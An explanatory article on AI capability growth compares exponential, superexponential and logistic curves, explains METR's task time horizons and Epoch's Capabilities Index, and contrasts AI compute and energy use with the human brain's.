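# Is AI capability growing exponentially, and how far is AI from the efficiency of the human brain?

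## What do "exponential growth" and "brain efficiency" refer to?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as writing programs, translating or proving theorems. Language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, now dominate the field. Their capability, meaning what they can do, has grown quickly, and researchers who fit curves to that growth disagree about its shape. Some see exponential growth, some see even faster growth, and some see the early part of a curve that will flatten. An older line of research examines how much more computing, data and energy a machine needs than the human brain for comparable work.

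### Inputs, efficiency and capability

Arguments about AI growth often confuse three quantities. Inputs are the computing, data, energy and money that developers put into a system. Capability is what the system can do. Efficiency is the result per unit of input. A company that spends ten times as much on computers has increased its inputs. If it then trains an equally good model for a tenth of the money, it has increased its efficiency, but capability hasn't changed.

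Efficiency also depends on which input one counts, since a system can use little data but a lot of electricity. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing a training method needs to reach that level. AI can be compared with the brain on computing, data or energy, and the results may differ.

The three quantities can change at very different rates. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, two inputs, the computing used to train the leading language models and the cost of training them, have grown fivefold and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The performance per dollar of AI chips, which is an efficiency, has risen 49% a year since 2023. Although the periods differ, multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar (3.5 × 1.49) gives about 5.2, close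 to the fivefold growth in computing. Most of the growth in training computing has therefore come from spending more.

Computing multiplies each year, but scores for capability have risen by a fixed number of points. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that training have gained 6 points a year. The fivefold annual growth in computing doesn't measure how fast capability is growing. The index has no natural unit, so whether 14 points a year is steady or accelerating progress depends on how much a point is taken to be worth.

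### Four kinds of growth

A quantity grows linearly if it increases by the same amount over equal periods, and exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor. Growth is superexponential if that factor rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Logistic growth is almost exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, forming an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid.

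The numbers below are invented. All four columns start at 1 and reach 2 after a year. After that, the linear column adds 1 each year and the exponential column doubles each year. The superexponential column multiplies by 2 in the first year, 2.5 in the second, 3 in the third and so on. The logistic column has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Superexponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
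| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 53 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 210 | 24.4 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 945 | 39.3 |
| 7 | 8 | 128 | 4,725 | 56.4 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 25,988 | 72.1 |

For the first three years, the logistic column is hard to tell from the exponential one. Logistic growth follows the equation *dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K)*, where *y* is the size so far, *r* the initial growth rate and *K* the ceiling. While *y* is small compared with *K*, the term in brackets is close to 1, so the equation is nearly *dy/dt = r·y*, which describes exponential growth. In year 3 the logistic value is about 7% below the exponential one, a difference that a 10% measurement error would hide. By year 5 the gap is 24%. The ceiling is also hard to estimate from early data, because raising it from 100 to 1,000 would change the year 3 value only from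 7.5 to 7.9.

The yearly gains in the logistic column grow until the curve passes its inflection point at half the ceiling. The largest gain, 17, comes in the year the value crosses 50. Someone who stopped measuring in year 6 would have seen only growing gains, although the yearly growth factor had already fallen from 2.0 to 1.6.

Hyperbolic curves, which are one kind of superexponential curve, reach infinity at a finite date. No real quantity can do that, so any forecast based on such a curve must fail at some point before then.

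### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios rather than equal amounts, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Superexponential growth bends upward from that line, while logistic and linear growth bend below it. Researchers use logarithmic axes to check whether a trend has changed, because a kink in a straight line is far easier to spot than a difference between two steep curves. However, these axes also make large differences look smaller, so the gap between 128 and 256 takes up no more room than the gap between 1 and 2.

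The doubling time expresses the same growth rate as a length of time:

doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 / ln(growth factor)

The doubling time is the elapsed time divided by the number of doublings, which is ln(growth factor) / ln 2. Training compute grows fivefold in twelve months, so it doubles every 12 × 0.693 / 1.609 = 5.2 months. Growth is also commonly measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Fivefold growth a year is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

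Researchers also use doubling times to measure growth in AI capability. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, estimated that the time horizon, the length of task that AI systems can complete, had doubled about every seven months over the preceding six years.

A doubling time is an average, so it can hide uneven growth. Epoch AI gives a doubling time of 1.7 years for chip performance per dollar, but this measure was nearly flat until the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. The growth rate also depends on the period chosen. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Both rates are exponential, but a single trend fitted to all the years would match neither.

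### Training a model and running it

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, together with a few similar numbers, are the model's parameters. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters based on examples and the model's mistakes on them (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference.

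The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, estimates that an English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so a trillion tokens are about 750 billion words.

The usual unit of computing is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) defines it as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP measures the amount of computing, while FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. The two are easy to confuse because some writers use "FLOPS" for the speed.

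A standard approximation connects these terms. The training paper *UberWeb* (2026) uses it in this form:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For every token in training, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, and working out how to adjust it takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6. For models that use only some of their parameters on any one token, only the active ones count. Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Carlsmith's example of a 2020 chip could perform about 10^14 FLOP/s. One such chip, running nonstop at full speed, would have needed about 550 years to do this training.

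Inference skips the adjustment and takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, which *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) gives as the common approximation. The same 8-billion-parameter model therefore uses about 16 billion FLOP per token. Training it took as much computation as generating 108 trillion tokens would, three times the number it trained on. Whether training or inference uses more computation over a model's life depends on how much people use it.

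It also depends on how long the model works on each answer. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens to reach an answer uses a hundred times the computing of a model of the same size that writes 100. Until recently, most gains in capability came from bigger training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that gains increasingly come from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, so a chart of training computing alone now leaves out part of what drives capability.

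### The brain in numbers

A neuron is a cell that receives electrical and chemical signals and passes them on. When incoming signals push the voltage across its membrane past a threshold, the neuron fires a brief electrical spike. The spike travels along a fibre to junctions with other cells, called synapses, where it can release a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Neuroscientists call the size of this effect the synapse's weight, which changes with experience. Artificial neural networks are loosely based on this process, which is why AI and neuroscience share many terms.

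The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, including 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, its folded outer layer (for example, in *The uniqueness of the human brain*). *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces this total to a 2009 study of just four men's brains, with counts between about 79 and 95 billion. A sample this small only narrows the average to between 73 and 99 billion. The one other whole-brain count Goriely found, from five women aged 71 to 84, averaged 67 billion. Both studies used the same method, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference. Goriely's own range is 61 to 99 billion.

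This doubt matters little for comparisons with AI, because the number of synapses is much less certain. Carlsmith cites estimates of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in total. By these estimates, a brain has at least 12,000 times as many synapses as the 8-billion-parameter model above has parameters, but synapses and parameters are rather different things. A finished model's parameters normally stay fixed while it runs, whereas synapses keep changing on many timescales. Brain cells also communicate by other routes, including direct electrical contacts and molecules that spread through the surrounding tissue.

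The brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly half a kilowatt-hour a day. In *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, Wang (2026) considers it still unclear why the brain works so efficiently. Those 20 watts cover learning as well as perception, memory, thinking and movement. A person has no separate training run, so anyone who compares a brain with an AI system must first decide whether to count the system's training, its running, or both.

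### Why the two questions belong together

Long before language models existed, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil projected the growth of computer hardware to estimate when it would equal the human brain. Carlsmith, who was studying when advanced AI might arrive for the funder Open Philanthropy, sets out the basic objection that hardware does nothing without the right software, which both men recognised. Machine learning strengthens this objection because developers get the software by training, which takes far more computing than running the result. In one case Carlsmith cites, training an image classifier took a billion times as much computing as using it to label a single picture.

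A forecast of this kind needs both a gap and a growth rate, and it will be wrong if the rate is for a different quantity. Suppose that AI needed 1,000 times as much computing as a brain for some task. Closing that gap would take about ten doublings, which is a little over four years at the growth rate of training computing but about 17 years at the growth rate of chip performance per dollar. Growth in training computing wouldn't make AI any more efficient, because developers would be supplying the extra computing and AI would still need 1,000 times as much as a brain.

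The size of the real gap is also unclear. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* collects published estimates of the brain's computing power that range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. Even a quantity that grows fivefold a year would take about 23 years to cross that range.

If AI turns out to be far less efficient than the brain, one interpretation is that it has a lot of room to improve. The brain reaches human performance on 20 watts, so that efficiency is physically possible. Carlsmith compares this inference to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. The old bridge shows that a certain number of bricks is enough, but a new one might need fewer.

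Others take inefficiency as a sign that current methods lack something. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, a perspective article from February 2026, notes that the brain uses less than a millionth of the power of the largest supercomputer, and argues that no AI model even attempts the "dynamical thinking" that people excel at. The power ratio is weak support for that claim, because a supercomputer can run many large jobs at once while a brain serves one person, but the argument about missing abilities does not depend on the ratio. If existing methods merely have room to improve, their efficiency should keep rising towards the brain's. If they lack something essential, efficiency should stall well short of the brain's, and further gains in capability would require larger inputs until someone finds what is missing.

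## How is the length of tasks AI can do measured, and how fast has it grown?

Most benchmarks are scored as a percentage, which cannot rise past 100 and has no obvious meaning outside the test. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, measures capability in human working time instead. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. The model's own working time isn't counted. AI agents, models that carry out tasks step by step with software tools, are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results. METR also doesn't count a series of separate short tasks as one long task. It treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since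 1,000 people could do them at the same time.

### Timing people and testing models

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the one shell script out of four files takes a person about three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and writing a script that converts data files, with only examples to show the conversion rules, takes 56 minutes. One of the longer tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, which takes about eight hours. The tasks came from three collections:

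- HCAST, with 97 tasks of between one minute and 30 hours
- RE-Bench, with seven machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each
- SWAA, with 66 tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, which METR wrote so that it could measure models from before 2023

The team hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. This averages the logarithms of the times, so the mean of one hour and four hours is two hours rather than two and a half. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no measured human time.

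Each model then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks with graded scores, the researchers set the pass mark at human performance. Many of the tasks are similar to one another. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a later version of the suite as about 80 families of up to 20 similar tasks. To keep large families from dominating the results, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

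The next step is to fit a curve to each model's passes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, which is why *h* is called the 50% horizon. The curve has the same S-shape as logistic growth, but it describes how success varies with task length, not growth over time.

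### A worked example

Suppose a model passes 80% of its attempts at 30-minute tasks and 20% of its attempts at eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. With natural logarithms, the formula above is equivalent to:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

The eight-hour tasks are 16 times as long as the 30-minute ones, and the odds of success on them are 16 times lower, so *β* is 1. Since the odds at 30 minutes are 4 to 1, *h*/30 = 4, and the horizon *h* is 120 minutes. The curve also predicts odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, on one-hour tasks. With real data, METR's software searches for the *h* and *β* that make the full record of passes and failures most likely, instead of solving for them from two points.

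The horizons and release dates of two models are enough to calculate a doubling time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision of its figures, gives a horizon of 121 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, 222 days later. The horizon grew by a factor of 2.64, which is ln 2.64 / ln 2 = 1.40 doublings, so each doubling took 158 days. The result depends heavily on which two models are compared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out only seven weeks before o3, with a horizon of 60 minutes, and starting from that model gives a doubling time of 113 days.

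METR therefore uses all the leading models. It plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line by regression. If the logarithms are to base 2, the slope is the number of doublings per day, and one divided by the slope is the doubling time in days. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that the release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons, so the exponential pattern is an empirical finding rather than a product of the method.

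### The published trend

From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. Kwa and colleagues fitted a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). They noted that o3 was clearly above the trend line and suggested that growth might have been faster since 2024.

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. It added 73, dropped 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or because a model could pass without really doing the work. The estimated doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, although METR kept its old figures for the three earliest models, which it could not easily test again. For models released since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days to 131.

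METR had also moved its tests to different evaluation software, but most of the change in the horizons came from the new tasks and from random variation between runs. The table gives some horizons, in minutes, on both versions of the suite, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
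| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Opus 4.5's time horizon is 54 times GPT-4's on the original suite and 91 times on the revised suite, which lowered the estimate for GPT-4 and raised the one for Opus 4.5. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and acknowledges that it had no strict rule for choosing them. That is a real weakness in a trend that people use to forecast years ahead. Still, the new doubling time is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days.

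METR changed the suite again in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new tests of public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

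| Published | Models and suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Models since 2019, original suite | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| January 2026 | Models since 2019, revised suite | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | Models since 2023, original suite | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| January 2026 | Models since 2023, revised suite | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026 | Models since 2024, revised suite | 89 days | 17-fold |

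Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in annual growth. The 89-day figure comes from the shortest period, and METR published no confidence interval for it, so it is less reliable than the figures in the two rows above it.

### Horizons at 50% and 80%

A 50% success rate is too low for most work, so METR also reports the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In the worked example, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. This gap helps explain why a model that can do some jobs lasting hours may still be unreliable in everyday use. When METR announced the method in March 2025, it judged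 that the best models could reliably complete only tasks of up to a few minutes.

The two horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, with doubling times of 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both horizons come from the same curve, which has only two adjustable parameters. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that a model's 80% horizon can fall because the model has improved at very hard tasks. Extra successes on the longest tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it drops below 80% at a shorter task length, even if the model does as well as before on short tasks.

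Much of the uncertainty in a 50% time horizon is about which task the model gets, rather than whether it will succeed on a given task. METR found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This variation matters more at the 80% success level. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, argues that METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, whereas users also face easier and harder ones. Hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy tasks raise it, so a model's success rate across all tasks falls to 80% at a much shorter length. The reanalysis estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high. If so, GPT-5's would be about two or three minutes rather than 25.

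Time horizons at 95% or 99% success rates would be even more useful for anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised, but METR doesn't publish them. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result, because a model can't reach 99% on a set of tasks if 2% of them are impossible.

### Errors that move the line and errors that tilt it

If METR had hired people who all took twice as long as typical professionals, every task would look twice as long and every horizon would be double its true value. The doubling time would be the same, because the whole line would move up on a logarithmic axis without changing slope. The error would only shift a forecast's dates, and the shift is smaller when growth is faster. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which is 23 months at a seven-month doubling time but 14 months at a doubling time of 131 days.

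*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late November 2026) tested how much uncertainty in the human task times affects the horizons and their trend. METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, even when it is based on a few attempts or on someone's estimate. Accounting for the uncertainty in those lengths widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

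METR's exclusion of failed human attempts is one likely source of systematic error in its task lengths. In HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. The people who failed would presumably have needed longer to finish, so the tasks are probably longer than recorded. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, the estimated time horizons rose by 28–47%.

METR expects an error in the opposite direction, because its contractors start each task new to the project, while an employee would already know it. Kwa and colleagues ran a small test of this with repairs and changes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times. A two-hour horizon based on contractors' times could therefore be 7 to 24 minutes if based on maintainers' times. This difference is much bigger than the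 one from failed attempts, and it means that a horizon always depends on what kind of worker is timed.

Errors in METR's task times change the slope of the trend only if they vary with task length. Suppose the times are right for one-minute tasks, but tasks listed as eight hours really take 16, with the error growing steadily in between on a logarithmic scale. Models that appeared to progress from one minute to eight hours, or 8.9 doublings, would actually have gone through 9.9, making the true doubling time 10% shorter than the published one. If the series had instead started at one hour, with the times right at that length, the same error at eight hours would turn three doublings into four and shorten the doubling time by a quarter. This kind of error can therefore distort a trend fitted only to recent models much more than the trend since 2019.

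ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and testing for this would take data that METR hasn't released. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

Something similar may have affected SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days on it, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. The benchmark's time estimates assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues suspect these estimates are especially low for the easier problems, which would understate the horizons of weaker models most and make growth look too fast.

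Defining the horizon differently can also change the measured growth rate. People, too, fail more often as tasks get longer, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% with the success rate of METR's human testers. The horizon becomes the longest task on which a model is more reliable than they are. It doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The 1.9-month estimate is fragile, because the success rates of models and humans fall at similar rates as tasks get longer, so a small improvement in a model can greatly change where the two curves cross. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that 50% is the natural standard.

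### When the long tasks run out

Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, was close to the limit of what METR's suite could measure. METR first estimated its horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval that reached 98 hours, as the newsletter Natural 20 reported in *The scariest chart in AI*. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted parameters from taking extreme values. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours. The 2.5-hour difference is longer than the whole horizon of o3, a leading model less than a year earlier, but it is only about a quarter of a doubling on the logarithmic scale and is small compared with the original confidence interval.

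The interval was so wide because the suite had few tasks hard enough for the model to fail. Cotra counts 19 tasks in the suite that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. The point where its curve crosses 50% therefore depended on a handful of tasks and on the assumption that success keeps falling smoothly on longer ones. If a model passed every task, the formula's best fit would be an infinite horizon.

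Adding longer tasks reduces the uncertainty, as the January revision showed. It raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated how long the others would take. Alexander Barry, who has analysed the data for METR, recalled hearing that only about 60% of these time estimates came within a factor of three of the measured times, for tasks that had both. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its results that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

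Timing people properly on tasks gets more expensive as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting each one, would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting task design. Cost constrained METR from the start. In a comment on abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), Thomas Kwa wrote that the team had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping acceptable error bars, and had already spent over $150,000.

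The November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, Newsroom America reports. This extended the test's range but made the new horizons hard to compare with the old ones. The January revision had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% even though the model had not changed, so comparing horizons from different suites is a poor way to calculate a growth rate.

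## Is progress speeding up, and what is behind it?

A fixed set of tasks can't measure further progress once models pass nearly all of them, so a long record of progress has to combine tests of different difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the version the index is based on in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, with funding and collaborators from Google DeepMind.

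### How the index joins benchmarks

The method gives each model *m* a capability *C_m*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D_b* and a slope *α_b*:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

The function σ has the same S shape as METR's time-horizon curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 50%. The predicted score is close to zero, or to the rate for guessing, when capability is far below the difficulty, and close to 100% when it is far above. The slope sets how fast the score climbs in between.

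Suppose, with invented numbers and every slope set to 1, that model A scores 88% on an easy test and 50% on a medium one. The logarithm of its odds on the easy test is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, so A is two units above that test. Its 50% puts it level with the medium test. Model B scores 88% on the medium test and 50% on a hard one, so B is two units above A. The formula then predicts each model's score on the test it hasn't taken, which is 12% for A on the hard test and 98% for B on the easy one.

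With real data, a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models this way without running new tests. They concede that a single number per model is too simple, and that developers can train for particular benchmarks without improving a model in general.

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, shows the best score rising from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index switched to a Bayesian version of the method on 4 November 2026, mainly to estimate uncertainty better.

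### The change of slope in 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The earlier rate is less certain, because Epoch extended the series back to December 2021 to measure it and advises caution with anything before 2023. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40%, but Epoch dates that change to October 2024.

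April 2024 is slightly too early for reasoning models to explain the change, because OpenAI didn't release the first ones until September. A sudden jump in scores could account for the gap. If reasoning models arrived with a one-off jump of about 3.3 points and then gained 14 points a year, against 6 for other models, the two trend lines would cross five months before the jump, in April. Fitting two joined lines to such data would therefore place the bend too early.

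Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change more thoroughly, on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a measure Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | Score *y* at time *t* | Kind of progress |
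|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | Constant speed |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One speed for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two joined lines | At most one change of speed, at the best-fitting date |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Speed rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speed rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Speed rises as a power of time |
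| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Speed multiplies by a fixed factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at t₀ |

For time horizons, these curves describe the logarithm of the length, so the straight line means the horizon grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means it grows faster than exponentially.

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch tested the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024, predicted the later ones, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main measure was the typical error over the next six months. Epoch also tried four ways of choosing the data, such as counting only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and dropped observations to see whether a different curve would perform best, but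 the broad conclusions stayed the same.

From 2023 onwards, progress on three of the four measures sped up rather than following a single straight line. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit these three measures best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A single straight line best fit the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. Developers have not trained models much for this setting. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a real change.

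The three measures that sped up also all lean towards programming and mathematics, so they are less independent than they look. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes them the easiest to train for with reinforcement learning. Epoch warns that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. *General capability*, an essay on the choice of scale, raises the possibility that the tests themselves produced the 2024 change.

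Epoch AI couldn't determine the exact growth rate, because several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the split. Steady and accelerating growth are hard to tell apart over short periods. At a steady 14 points a year, the index gains 7 points in six months and 42 in three years. If the speed starts at 14 points a year and rises by 25% a year, the index gains 7.4 points in six months and 60 in three years. The difference after six months is less than half a point, whereas the 90% interval that Epoch AI gives for a single model, o1-mini, is five points wide. After three years the difference is 18 points, close to the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

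The split also could not have been made before reasoning models existed, and it does not help predict when the next new method will arrive.

### Forecasts of superexponential growth

Some forecasters expect time horizons to grow superexponentially. The best-known such forecast is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the usual reason, which is that a model that has learned to plan and correct its own errors over several weeks should need to learn little more to work for several months. On this view, each doubling of the horizon takes less new skill than the one before.

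Another argument for faster-than-exponential growth comes from how the horizon is defined. An AI that could do anything a skilled person can, however long the task takes, might pass every task in a test of this kind, and its measured horizon would then have no upper limit. If such an AI is ever built, the horizon must grow faster than any exponential before then.

A commenter on Todd's article once accepted the argument about planning but no longer does. The commenter's reason is that junior programmers can handle tasks of several weeks without being as good as senior ones at guiding a million-line project over several years. Longer tasks may need different skills. This objection seems right about people, but a model trained directly on long projects might still learn those skills faster than a junior programmer does.

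Whether doubling times are constant or shrinking matters a great deal for long-term forecasts but has little effect on next year's data. METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If the horizon doubles every four months from there, it reaches 96 hours after a year and 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, after 30 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches about 125 hours after a year and 2,000 hours after 22 months, and becomes infinite after 40 months (4 / 0.1). The difference between 96 and 125 hours is far too small for METR to have detected in early 2026, when its interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

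*AI 2027*'s curve started out too steep. Its graph put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5 reached 25 minutes in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 about an hour in February 2026, according to Todd. One of the scenario's authors replied to the GPT-5 result that the graph was a simplified version of their model, and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the full version. That may be true, but the simplified graph is what most readers saw.

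Plain extrapolation then failed in the other direction, by predicting too little progress. In January 2026 the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, then raised the forecast to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend continued. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by early March, which made the forecast look much too cautious.

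The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) also brought forward its forecast of when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because he cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Lifland cut his to 4.5). Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that such a system would need, from three years to one. He based that second change on his judgement of Opus 4.6, and it could not have come from a horizon measurement.

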